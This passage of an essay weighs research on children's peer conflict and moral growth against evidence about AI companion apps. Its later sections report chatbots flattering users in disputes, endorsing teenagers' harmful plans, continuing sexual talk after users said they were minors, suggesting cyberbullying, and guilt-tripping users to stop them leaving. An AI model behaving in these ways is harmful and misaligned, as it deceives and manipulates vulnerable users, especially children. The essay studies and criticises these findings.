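The raw counts are less favourable to friends than these percentages are. Conversations with mothers were three to four times as long. Six-year-olds gave their mothers 80 reasons, or between six and seven per child, while those paired with friends gave 43 among twice as many children, or fewer than two each. Mothers also raised possibilities that no pair of friends did, such as giving Max his push and then going back to the see-saw. The study shows that four-year-olds challenge friends more readily than they challenge their mothers, but Mammen and colleagues did not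 test the children afterwards, so it can't show which conversations taught them more.

### A study that points the other way

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from a four-year study that Lawrence Walker, Karl Hennig and Tobias Krettenauer published in 2000. They followed children from about the age of ten and examined how the growth of their moral reasoning was related to how they discussed dilemmas with parents and friends. If transactive argument drives development, the children who experienced more of it should have advanced further.

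Li and Tomasello (2022), in *Disagreement, justification, and equitable moral judgments*, report that transactive talk had no strong relation to development in one study. Children in that study did better when their partners asked for their opinions, checked their understanding by repeating those opinions back, and encouraged them. Walker and his colleagues recommended "a gentle Socratic style" of drawing out reasoning. In Kruger's experiment, by contrast, conversations in which the partner asked and the girl explained had no relation to her later score.

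The two findings may be compatible. Kruger tested the girls straight after one conversation, and she suggested at the time that questioning might be more effective over a longer period. A sharp objection could make a child doubt a view within minutes, while being asked for reasons over many years could make the child used to having them.

The four-year study also has a weakness that Kruger's does not, because nobody assigned children to their parents or friends. Mammen and colleagues cite a 1991 study, which Walker also worked on, in which parents gave simpler explanations to children who scored lower on moral reasoning. Encouraging talk might therefore be partly a response to a child who already reasons well. The same doubt applies to the older findings in favour of transactive talk, so this weakness is no reason to prefer them.

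### Disagreeing with a hedgehog

Li and Tomasello tried to determine causation by controlling what the child's partner said. Over Zoom, they tested 129 American children aged four to five and a half, mostly from well-off, educated families. The experimenter operated the partner, a hedgehog puppet named Hedgy.

At this age children tend to want equal shares whatever the circumstances. Many will give two boys the same number of cookies even when told that only one of them has missed breakfast. Li and Tomasello counted it as progress when a child gave more to whoever had the better claim.

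Each child first decided six stories about time with toys and tidying up with Hedgy. Depending on the group, Hedgy always agreed or always disagreed, and either asked the child for a reason or did not. Hedgy then left for a nap, and the child decided six new stories about cookies and punishments. The table shows the percentage of answers to the new stories that favoured the more deserving child, excluding stories in which both children had an equal claim.

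| | Hedgy had not asked for reasons | Hedgy had asked for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgy had agreed | 24% | 36% |
| Hedgy had disagreed | 45% | 34% |

Only the difference between 24 and 45 per cent was statistically reliable. The benefit of disagreement on its own therefore carried over to new stories, even though Hedgy never explained its view or tried to reach a compromise. Li and Tomasello suggest that disagreement signals to a child that they may have missed something. Asking for reasons had helped while Hedgy was there, but the benefit did not clearly last. It may have been too much for four-year-olds to hear disagreement and then immediately have to give a reason.

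This is the cleanest evidence that disagreement can change children's moral judgment, but the experiment did not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of hearing another answer. When a child wanted equal shares for two children with unequal claims, Hedgy proposed giving more to the one with the better claim, which the researchers counted as the more mature answer. A child could have learned from this that unequal answers were allowed, without thinking any harder about fairness. The children's explanations do not rule that out. Those who had met disagreement gave a fair unequal share and a valid reason for it in 33 per cent of cases, against 19 per cent for those who had met only agreement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

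The study also had no group of children who decided the first six stories alone. Every child had a partner who either agreed or disagreed, so it is unclear how much of the difference arose because disagreement advanced children's thinking and how much because six rounds of agreement reinforced what they already thought. The second possibility matters as much as the first to anyone worried about agreeable AI companions.

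Hedgy was also hardly a peer. It had no cookies at stake, and the child would never have to play with it again. So whatever benefit these children got from disagreement, they got it without most of the features that made the dispute at the wall one between equals.

### A year of talking about books

The largest of these studies is also the closest to ordinary school life. Gasser, Preisig and colleagues (2026), in *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions*, followed 704 Swiss children with an average age of ten. They randomly assigned 21 classes to a discussion programme and 20 to their usual language lessons. In the programme, children learned how to ask open questions, give reasons and challenge one another politely. Over the school year they read up to four children's books about exclusion and conflict among friends and discussed them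 in small groups. A teacher kept the conversation going but left much of its direction to the children.

Three times that year, every child wrote for ten minutes about a new dilemma. In one, a boy has promised to show a newcomer around at break, but his friends press him to play football instead. At the start, about 60 per cent of the essays in both sets of classes gave no moral or group-based reason. By the summer this had fallen to 35 per cent in the programme classes and 50 per cent in the others. The average number of moral reasons per essay rose from 0.36 to 0.68 with the programme and from 0.40 to 0.46 without it. Few children in either group weighed fairness against loyalty, though the share rose somewhat faster in the programme classes.

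In a 15-minute discussion at the end of the year, the average child in the programme built on a classmate's remark 4.4 times and challenged one only 0.6 times. Both figures were far higher than in the comparison classes. Gasser and colleagues conclude from earlier research that challenges are not strictly necessary for moral reasoning to improve, because children who listen and add to what others say also have to fit several viewpoints together. Their own results are consistent with this but do not prove it, because every programme class received the full programme and the study did not test a version without challenges.

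The comparison classes did not get a different programme that was equally new and intensive, so extra attention or novelty may explain part of the gain. Gasser and colleagues also accept that some children may have written what they thought sounded good, and they did not test the children again after the summer. No one checked whether a boy who wrote that you should wait for the newcomer would do so while his own friends were calling him to the pitch.

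### Helpful or indispensable

Premise 1 can mean that disagreement with peers contributes to moral understanding, or that it is necessary for it. The experiments give moderate support to the first, weaker claim. In randomized experiments in Atlanta, on Zoom and in Swiss classrooms, children from four to about eleven made gains in the predicted direction. But the evidence is strongest for talk in which a child reasons actively with someone who takes the reasons seriously. Disagreement is one good way to start such talk, and the four-year study suggests that encouragement and questions can also sustain it. The gains are modest, and most of the experiments measured them within an hour.

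This research does not show that peer disagreement is necessary, and some of it suggests otherwise. A puppet changed children's answers, and daughters who argued with their mothers as equals reasoned better afterwards than daughters who did not. A more basic limitation is that each experiment added some discussion to a childhood that presumably already contained plenty of quarrels, so the results do not tell us what happens when children have much less disagreement than usual. None of these studies compared such children with others who were alike in other respects.

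The experiments could also underestimate what real quarrels teach. Children who discuss Max and the see-saw have nothing to lose and don't have to live with the outcome. No one in these studies risked losing a friend, a risk that is central for Youniss and Tomasello. The experiments could equally overestimate what quarrels teach, because the researchers chose problems with reasonable arguments on both sides, told the children to explain themselves, and usually kept the pair talking until they agreed. On a playground, one child can shout, sulk or walk off with the ball before anyone has given a reason.

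## Harmful conflict and the other sources of moral growth

Tom could have ended the drainpipe dispute by twisting Nadia's arm until she gave up her last life. He could also have spent the next week persuading the class not to play with her. Premise 1 can hardly mean that experiences like these improve a child's grasp of fairness. A child who sees less of other children will probably have fewer of these harmful experiences, as well as fewer useful arguments.

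### Kinds of conflict

Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, distinguish conflicts by how people conduct and end them. In a constructive conflict, the two sides stay fairly calm, negotiate and reach a roughly equal result. In a coercive one, someone gets angry and uses threats or force to win. Other conflicts stop without being resolved, as when the 13-year-old and the friend who passed on the secret say no more about it.

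Aggression is behaviour intended to hurt, and most quarrels do not involve it. In a 1981 study, Eisenberg and Garvey watched young children dispute who should have a toy. The children mostly insisted, and they used physical force in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. Bullying is repeated aggression against someone who cannot easily fight back. In the National Academies' *Building Capacity to Reduce Bullying* (2014), the psychologist Thomas Dishion said it is usually a planned attack rather than an emotional reaction. Because the two children are not on equal terms, bullying is not peer conflict in the sense of premise 1.

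Coercion can occur between equals, so Premise 1 covers it. But Laursen and Hafen found no evidence that coercive disagreements benefit anyone. The research that linked conflict to benefits always described constructive conflict. Premise 1 is therefore defensible only for disagreements that children conduct with some restraint, and how many of their quarrels they conduct that way depends partly on their age.

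### What children do in real quarrels

In 2001 Laursen, Finkelstein and Townsend Betts pooled the available studies of how peers settle conflicts. Negotiation was the most common method overall. Children used coercion most and young adults least, while adolescents mixed negotiation with coercion and walking away. The analysis included few studies because researchers had measured conflict in many different ways. *The dimensionality of the Conflict Resolution Styles Inventory across age and relationships* (Trifan, Meeus and Branje, 2024) connects the decline of coercion to children's growing ability to see another person's point of view, which compromise requires.

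Some of this change comes early. In *The influence of children's emotional comprehension on peer conflict resolution strategies* (2023), average scores for positive strategies rose from 11.7 among three-year-olds to 18.6 among five-year-olds. Scores for negative strategies were lower only in the oldest group.

But children may describe better behaviour than they practise. The 2001 analysis found a gap between what people did in real conflicts and what they said they would do in imaginary ones, though it narrowed with age. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Conflict Resolution* says that the growth of compromise may be confined to hypothetical cases. Noakes and Rinaldi (2006), in *Age and Gender Differences in Peer Conflict*, questioned 60 Canadian fourth-graders and 60 eighth-graders. The older pupils reported more frequent disputes and favoured more cooperative strategies. But they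 were no more likely to report constructive tactics when describing how they had ended their own disputes (38 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of the younger pupils).

If six-year-olds had less conflict with their peers, they would grab and shout much less, but they would also bargain somewhat less. It is not obvious that this would be a gain. On Selman's account, a child who never grabs the ball never learns that grabbing ends the game. On Dishion's account, however, a child who escalates and sees the other back down is more likely to escalate next time. Coercion may therefore teach a child to stop or to continue, depending on whether it works.

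### How much conflict is useful

Laursen and Hafen propose that the benefits of constructive conflict rise steeply with the first few disagreements and then level off. Avoiding every disagreement has a downside, because people who do so have to suppress what they need. They expect coercive conflict to bring no such benefit and to cause harm that grows with each additional episode.

These curves are hypotheses, but a 2007 study by Adams and Laursen provides some support. It examined how adolescents' school grades, social withdrawal and delinquency varied with how often they had conflicts with parents and friends. In good relationships, adolescents who reported an average amount of conflict did as well as or better than those who reported none, but conflict above the average was associated with worse results. In poor relationships, any increase in conflict was associated with worse results,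 even at the lowest levels.

The study cannot establish that the conflict was responsible, because failing at school and getting into trouble also give parents and friends reasons to argue with a teenager. It also did not measure moral judgment. But if the pattern is causal, a child with several good friends could have far fewer arguments with them and still keep most of the benefit, while a child whose only friend is unkind might be better off without the arguments.

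### Friends who reward rule-breaking

Peers can also do harm when they get on well. A boy tells a friend that he stole a bike light, the friend laughs, and the boy tells a bigger story next time. Dishion called this deviancy training. The review *When Being Bad Feels Good* traces the idea to learning theory, in which people imitate what they see others do and repeat what brings a reward. *Observed Normativity and Deviance in Friendship Dyads’ Conversations About Sex* reports that when researchers filmed adolescents talking with friends, more talk about breaking rules, and more approval of it, was associated with later violence, drug use and other problem behaviour.

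Boys who steal may choose friends who find stealing funny, or those friends may influence them to steal. *Adolescent Deviance and Cyber-Deviance* sets out this dispute between selection and socialisation, and *Antisocial cognition as a mediator of the peer influence effect* found signs of both. *Beyond deviancy-training* (2019) followed 184 adolescents from the age of 13 to 27. Those with delinquent friends got on less and less well with their peers during adolescence, even after the researchers accounted for the adolescents' own delinquency. This makes selection a less complete explanation, but another difference between the adolescents could still explain the result.

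Experiments provide better evidence. *When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) reviewed two controlled trials of programmes meant to keep young people out of trouble. Both programmes brought peers together, and both increased problem behaviour compared with the control groups, especially among those already at high risk. One began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, and McCord suspected that the boys at its summer camps had encouraged each other in delinquency or in boasting about it.

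Adults had put these groups together, so the trials are weaker evidence about friendships that children choose. Youth Today reported that use of the theory seemed to have gone beyond what its authors intended. Even so, for a boy whose closest friends shoplift, an evening alone with a companion app could keep him out of trouble. Dishion and Tipsord (2011) add in *Peer Contagion in Child and Adolescent Social and Emotional Development* that a history of rejection by peers makes young people more open to this influence, while supervision and positive parenting protect them.

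### Parents who explain

Parents also matter to premise 4, which says that nothing else makes up for lost peer conflict. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman thought that children acquire much of their concern for others when a parent disciplines them. A parent can threaten or punish, or can withdraw affection. Hoffman was most interested in a third method he called induction, where the parent explains how the child's act affected someone else.

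Suppose Tom's father tells him, "Nadia cried all the way home because you said she couldn't play." If Tom pictures this, he feels some of her distress, and because he caused it, the feeling turns into guilt. Hoffman believed that after enough of these conversations, a child starts to feel guilty just thinking about the act, even with no parent in the room. The parent has to be firm enough to get the child's attention, but not so harsh that the child becomes frightened and thinks about the punishment instead of the victim.

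In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class seventh-graders whose mothers used induction showed more guilt over wrongdoing and other signs of conscience. They found little such connection among working-class children. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, since parents find it easier to reason with a child who already cares.

Hoffman estimated that parents try to change a young child's behaviour about 50 times a day. Most of those occasions have nothing to do with other children, so they would still occur if peer conflict fell. But parents can use induction only when the child has hurt somebody. If Tom rarely plays with other children, his father has fewer chances to talk with him about hurting a friend, and must rely on the times Tom hurts someone in the family.

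Families also give children plenty of practice arguing. In *Children's Conflict Tactics With Mothers*, Klimes-Dougan and Kopp (1999) found that conflict between mothers and children peaks at 30 months, when children mostly refuse, and that preschoolers increasingly negotiate. Older children negotiate about fairness in particular. In *Flirting with resistance*, a 13-year-old girl argued that her parents should divide the chores equally, so that one child did not end up with two bathrooms and the laundry. In *Children's agency in parent–child, teacher–pupil and peer relationship contexts*, children reported negotiation and persuasion most often in their dealings with teachers.

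*The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features in Self- and Other-Perceptions* confirms that adolescents report more conflict with their parents than with their peers. Conflict with parents is therefore not scarce, but it differs from conflict with peers because a parent can end an argument by giving an order. Toroi (2023), in *The Causes of Adolescent Peer Conflict*, cites a comparison by Adams and Laursen in which conflicts with parents involved more coercion, while those between friends more often ended evenly or with no winner. Laursen and Hafen also observe that teenagers' conflicts with parents are often about independence, and those with close peers about loyalty and intimacy. A girl may negotiate her bedtime with her parents for years without learning how to respond when a friend tells others her secret.

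### Brothers and sisters

Siblings are closer to being equals, and they quarrel a lot. The British psychologist Judy Dunn spent years watching young children at home with their siblings. She found that even two-year-olds knew how to upset a sibling, could sometimes comfort one, and appealed to the family's rules when it suited them. According to Laursen and Hafen's summary, Dunn's later work linked conflict with siblings and friends to a better understanding of other people's feelings. The quality of toddlers' arguments also predicted their social skills a few years later.

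Sibling conflict has most of the features of the dispute at the wall. Both children want the same thing, neither can control the other's reply, and each sees the other get hurt. But siblings are usually unequal in strength or knowledge, and neither can leave the relationship. A boy who cheats his sister at cards won't lose her as he might lose a friend, so he has less reason to find terms she can accept. Coercive sibling conflict also predicted a steeper rise in antisocial behaviour across early and middle adolescence in one study that Laursen and Hafen cite.

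A child with a sister two years younger would therefore lose only part of this experience if they had less conflict with friends, but an only child has no sibling conflict to make up for the loss.

### Intuition and early dispositions

The American social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral judgment through a quick intuition and find reasons for it afterwards. In his best-known example, people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with no risk of pregnancy and no harm to either. Many readers insist that it was wrong even after each of their reasons has been refuted.

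If Haidt is right, experiments that score children's reasons may measure how well they defend a verdict more than how they reach it. A child who argued less with friends might then become worse at defending moral verdicts without becoming worse at reaching them. But Haidt also thinks that children's intuitions take their particular shape from the customs of the people around them, including other children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024) he argues that children need unsupervised play, in which they have to settle their own disputes. On his view, children who spent less time together could lose something that a reasoning test would not detect.

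Another possibility is that part of morality is present before children have had any real conflicts. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was trying to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Several later studies found a weaker preference.

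Then 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with 567 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper, about what chance would produce. The laboratories showed videos instead of the original live puppet show, and some babies may find a cartoon harder to follow. But the sample was large enough that the result seriously weakens the claim that babies reliably prefer helpers.

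Premise 1 would still hold even if the original finding were correct. A baby who prefers a helper does not yet know whether a promise to one friend outweighs another friend's need. An inborn preference would give children a starting point that no AI companion could remove, but they would still have most of morality to learn.

### Children who saw less of other children

Most children have all of these sources as well as peers, so the best test of premise 4 would be to study a group of children who had much less contact with peers but were otherwise ordinary. Nobody can create such a group deliberately. The pandemic school closures came closest to producing one.

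The economist Andrew Bacher-Hicks and his colleagues found that internet searches about school bullying and cyberbullying fell by 30 to 35 per cent when American schools moved online in the spring of 2020, then partly recovered as classrooms reopened. Searches are an indirect measure, but the researchers found that search volume had tracked the amount of bullying pupils reported before the pandemic. Less time with peers was evidently a relief for some children.

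After pupils returned to school, 87 per cent of US public schools reported in a 2022 National Center for Education Statistics survey that the pandemic had harmed pupils' social and emotional development. In the same survey, 56 per cent reported more classroom disruption through misconduct. Children may have fallen out of practice at getting along, but illness, bereavement, parents' lost jobs and months of missed teaching could also explain these reports. The survey relied on schools' impressions and had no comparison group of children who had lived through the same two years with their friends around them. It also did not measure whether pupils' judgements of right and wrong had changed.

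Research on only children goes back further, though it concerns a lack of siblings. In 1986 Toni Falbo and Denise Polit combined 115 studies and found that only children were about as well adjusted and sociable as other children. But in 2004 the sociologists Douglas Downey and Dennis Condron reported that American kindergarten teachers rated children with siblings as better at getting along with classmates. The difference did not appear among older pupils in a 2013 study of more than 13,000 pupils in grades 7 to 12, in which Downey and Donna Bobbitt-Zeher found that classmates named only children as friends just as often as anyone else.

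One explanation is that children without siblings catch up by spending years at school with their peers. If so, these studies are less reassuring about AI companions than they first appear, because companions might reduce that contact.

Lisa Cameron and her colleagues (2013) studied China's one-child policy by having 421 adults in Beijing, born shortly before or after it began, play games for real money. Those who had grown up without siblings because of the policy trusted their partners less and returned less of the money that partners had entrusted to them. The study measured behavior, which is rare in this field. But the younger participants had also grown up in a richer and more commercial country, so it is difficult to separate the effect of having no siblings from the effect of those changes.

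Downey also worked on the most direct test of whether children's social skills have declined. In *Kids These Days* (2020), he and Benjamin Gibbs compared two large samples of American children, one that started kindergarten in 1998 and one that started in 2010. From kindergarten to fifth grade, teachers rated how well each child made friends, got along with different people and showed sensitivity to others' feelings. The later group had grown up with far more screens but scored as well as the earlier one. Even heavy screen users developed at much the same rate, with a slight exception for children who played online games or visited social networks many times a day.

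Teachers may have unknowingly lowered their standards over those 12 years, so the ratings could hide a decline. The study also covered children only up to about age 11 and ended before today's AI companions existed. Still, it shows that how children spend their time can change a lot without a visible change in how they treat one another.

### How large a loss would matter

If the benefits of conflict level off, as Laursen and Hafen suppose, the number of disagreements a child still has matters more than the number lost. A girl who goes from ten disagreements a week with her friends to seven probably loses little, while one who goes from two to none may lose nearly everything that such disagreements could teach her. An average fall of 10 per cent would therefore be unimportant if every child lost a little, but serious if a tenth of children stopped arguing with friends altogether.

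Age should matter too, although Laursen and Hafen acknowledge that hardly anything is known about its effect. Parents and siblings can provide much of what peers do for a five-year-old. They are a poorer substitute at 13, when quarrels are about trust and betrayal and the child often has other disputes with a parent. Losing some of what peers provide might therefore do more harm if it starts in early adolescence than an equal loss would in kindergarten, even though the younger child has more to learn.

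The children most at risk would be those with one or two good friends, no siblings, and parents who give orders without explaining them. Those with cruel or delinquent friends might benefit from the same change. These gains and losses could cancel out in a survey average. Temperament and ability probably also matter. *Patterns of Conflict Experience That Emerge in Peer Reports and Personal Narratives* divided 198 pupils in grades 3 to 6 into managers, avoiders and sustainers of conflict. Avoiders have the most use for an easy way to escape conflict. A 2026 study by Selover, Laursen and others linked time alone with screens to later social and emotional problems in young children who had difficulty with spoken language.

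The number of quarrels might also stay the same while young people leave more of them unresolved. Many teenagers left quarrels unresolved long before chatbots. In a small 1997 study, Marcela Raffaelli found that girls often withdrew from conflicts with peers, and that 90 per cent of the conflicts they withdrew from stayed unresolved. To detect a change, researchers would have to follow particular quarrels for days or weeks and record whether anybody went back to talk.

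## What "frictionless" means and how far it is true of companions

Premise 2 is that AI companions do not give children the kind of conflict they can learn from. Critics often go further and call companions frictionless. The word covers at least six properties, and an app may have some but not others.

A companion may agree with whatever the user tells it. It may listen to the same quarrel forty times, at any hour, without losing patience. It has no needs of its own, so a 13-year-old never has to ask how its day went. It normally cannot end the friendship if the child is selfish. On many apps the user can edit a reply, or discard it and generate another. Users can often redesign the character too. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), an interview published by UNICEF, describes apps that let users choose a companion's eye colour and gender, and whether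 it is shy or talkative.

Researchers have measured agreement far more than the other five, but users seldom complain about it. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for parents and for teenagers, found that parents raised it occasionally and teenagers rarely. One parent said the AI "goes along with her instead of saying she's wrong" and tries to rescue even a bad idea.

### Why companions agree and never tire

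The usual explanation for agreement is that developers train chatbots on people's approval. Late in a model's development, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people prefer replies that take their side, the model learns to produce them. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, found a difference of this sort in the data developers use, where 38 per cent of preferred replies to requests for advice validated the user's feelings, compared with 33 per cent of rejected ones.

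That gap is small, and approval may not be the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models after each stage of training. Before the models were trained on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models seem to have learned most of their sycophancy earlier, from ordinary text and from example conversations that developers chose. All three models were small, so the pattern may differ in the larger ones behind commercial products.

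Companions are patient because software does not get tired and because companies that sell subscriptions or advertising earn more when people keep talking. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent identical opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more flattery, although the same profit motive might be expected to produce one. In their experiment with 1,500 people, participants found a deliberately more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But these participants were making decisions such as how to invest money, and a lonely teenager may want something different from a companion.

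### Taking the user's side

The ELEPHANT benchmark, a standard set of test questions, draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The models protected the writer's self-image, for instance by validating their feelings or softening the criticism, 46 percentage points more often than human commenters did. One writer had deceived their partner of two years by pretending to be unemployed. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

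The readers may sometimes have been wrong, so the benchmark includes a test that depends less on their verdict. It takes 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had cleared and pairs each with the other party's version of the quarrel. For each account, the model has to say whether the person telling it is in the wrong. On average, models cleared both parties in 48 per cent of conflicts. The rate ranged from 15 per cent for the Claude and Gemini models to 68 per cent for a small model from Meta. With a model like that, the 13-year-old and the friend who passed on the secret could each describe the quarrel and be told they had done nothing wrong.

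This is good evidence that a model's verdict depends on who is asking, but it may overstate the flattery. GPT-4o wrote the second versions, and some make a good case for the teller. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. A person who heard only the mother's account might take her side too.

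*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the pairs and newer models from four companies. It put the questions through both the programming interface (API) that developers and researchers use and the apps that the public uses. The table shows how often each company's model cleared both parties.

| Company | 2025 model, mainly through the API | 2026 model through the API | 2026 model in the public app |
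|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15% | 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 15% | 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 22% | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | 65% | 82% | 43% |

The API figures show no general improvement between 2025 and 2026, as two companies' rates fell slightly and two rose. More importantly, three of the four models were about twice as likely to clear both parties of blame in the app, where a teenager would use them, as through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may instruct their apps to be warmer, but their study could not identify the cause.

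Such figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced the tested model as ChatGPT's default while the researchers were still collecting answers. Both studies tested general-purpose chatbots with posts from a forum for adults and older teenagers, so they give only indirect evidence about what Replika or a Character.AI character would tell a 13-year-old.

### When a teenager proposes something harmful

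Tests with invented teenagers bear more directly on companion products. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) reports a test of ten therapy and companion bots. Clark, the psychiatrist who had noticed patients becoming over-involved with companions, posed as three troubled teenagers and put six bad proposals to each bot. He pressed for a clear answer and counted only explicit support.

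The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. Clark gives an endorsement rate of 58 per cent for the two companion bots, Nomi and Replika, and 25 per cent for the other eight, which were acting as therapists. However, his counts for each bot imply a rate of 67 per cent for the companions, with five endorsements from Nomi and three from Replika. Both companion figures are rough because they are based on only 12 answers. Two of the other eight bots were characters on Character.AI, itself a companion platform, so the comparison does not neatly separate companions from other bots.

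The bots' responses depended as much on the kind of proposal as on the kind of bot. None of the ten supported trying cocaine, and only one supported taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month and speak to no human being. Some offered to draft a letter to her parents defending the plan. The bots were firm about dangers easily recognised from a single word, but much less firm about a withdrawal from other people that the girl presented as looking after herself. Several bots objected to a proposal at first but gave way when Clark pressed them.

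Other tests also found companions worse than general-purpose assistants. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on scenarios in which teenagers faced suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug problems. Paediatricians who did not know which chatbot wrote each reply judged 83 per cent of the assistants' replies appropriate, against 22 per cent of the companions'. They also rated the companions as less empathetic.

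*Social AI Companions*, a report by the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes how companions responded when testers brought up tensions with other people. When one tester asked for help getting revenge on someone, the companion enthusiastically suggested cyberbullying and turning other people against the target. When testers mentioned that friends were worried about how much they used the app, companions discouraged them from listening. The group chose these examples to support its case for keeping under-18s off companions and gives no rates, so they show that such responses can happen but not how often they do.

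*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 retest of Clark's study. Twelve clinicians helped design scenarios in which an AI system played a teenager aged 13 to 17, and the researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots through their APIs. The chatbots failed 43.3 per cent of the safety checks. When the researchers told the chatbots the user's age and instructed them to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence, they failed 24.9 per cent.

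These percentages are not comparable with Clark's, because a chatbot could fail by missing a warning sign as well as by endorsing a bad idea. But the chatbots still did worse under pressure, as Clark had found. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit on diagnosis, medication or drug misuse, failures rose by 10 to 12 percentage points without the added instructions. The clearest progress is in responding to explicit danger. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better to direct statements such as "I want to end it." But Mock and colleagues still found failures in 52 per cent of cases with indirect signs of suicide risk, and the added instructions made no difference.

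### Trouble that users did not ask for

Many teenagers describe companions as hard work, which complicates the view, supported by the evidence so far, that companions resist their users too little. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi's *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers.

Some users gave a character one role and it took on another. One set up a parent figure, and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another said during a roleplay that they were under age, and the sexual language continued. A third told the chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would not. Several edited the replies themselves to stop unwanted advances. These users needed the editing feature as a defence, although it is usually counted as a sign of how little a companion resists.

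Other posts describe companions that seemed to have needs. A character appeared upset when its user planned to be away for a while. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot was not real. Companions also failed their users in ways that friends do not. They forgot shared history despite repeated reminders, and an update changed one character's personality so much that its user regarded it as dead. Another user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack.

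The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers searched for words to do with attachment, distress and overuse, so their sample was less likely to include trouble-free use. An AI classifier picked out posts whose writers were probably 13 to 17, using clues such as mentions of exams and parents, and nobody verified the ages. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95 per cent of those it labelled as teenagers' were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts. The published quotations are paraphrased to protect the writers.

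Direct tests confirm some of these accounts. When Firmino tested companion apps, she told them she was a child. Firmino and Vosloo report that some of the apps immediately began explicit sexual conversations and that only one showed strong protections.

The best measurements concern what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular apps in which an AI system posed as a user, chatted and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 31 per cent for Replika and 26.5 per cent for Character.AI. Most often the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other responses implied that leaving would hurt the companion, ignored the goodbye, or hinted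 at something the user would miss. In some roleplays the character grabbed the user's arm. These responses came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never responded manipulatively, which shows that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

These replies prolong conversations, at least with adults. In an experiment with 1,161 Americans, participants stayed for another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary goodbye, and for 98 seconds after reading "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra conversation, and enjoyment explained none of it. Guilt did not explain it either, but participants had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, whereas the teenagers who wrote about guilt on Reddit had often used theirs for much longer. Even when a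 chatbot pleaded or threatened, many participants replied politely, as they might have to a person.

### How this differs from a quarrel between children

Companions therefore create friction in the broad sense. Premise 2 depends on whether this friction has the features that seem to make a dispute like Nadia and Tom's instructive.

The user, the character and the company do not have equal power, and no two of them ever have to find a rule that both accept. A user who dislikes a reply can rewrite it, and one who tires of a character can design another. When a character ignores a user's refusal, the imbalance is reversed, and the user has to use the editing tools because objecting has failed. The company can also change or withdraw the character without asking the user.

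A companion also has no real stake in the disagreement. If the 13-year-old persuades it that the friend deserved to be shut out, it loses nothing by agreeing. The company could lose a customer, but that gives it a reason to avoid the argument.

Companions can surprise their users, as other children do. But when a character forgets the friend's name or turns a conversation about the quarrel into a romance, the user is dealing with a malfunction rather than another view of what happened, and can correct it without considering anyone's reasons.

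A companion's appearance of hurt is more seriously misleading. When Tom tells Nadia that she can't play, her reaction shows him what exclusion does to someone. A companion that pleads with a user not to log off can make the user feel guilty, even though logging off wrongs nobody. A teenager who takes the pleading seriously might come to believe that spending time with other people is a kind of betrayal.

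Users can lose a companion, but rarely because of how they treated it. An outage affects considerate and inconsiderate users alike, so children cannot learn from it what Youniss thought they learn from the risk of losing a friend. Users can leave at any time, though some apps make leaving unpleasant.

Much of the friction companions produce is closer to coercive conflict, for which Laursen and Hafen found no benefit. Premise 2 is therefore largely right about constructive conflict, although "frictionless" describes the products poorly.

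The main exception is that a chatbot can give its user a better reason. In just over half of the ELEPHANT conflicts, models told at least one of the two parties that they were in the wrong. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured arguments for what the user was already inclined to do, but it also raised opposing ones. After talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices. So a chatbot may well tell the 13-year-old that the friend deserves a chance to explain. But many apps let users who dislike a reply generate a different one by pressing a button.

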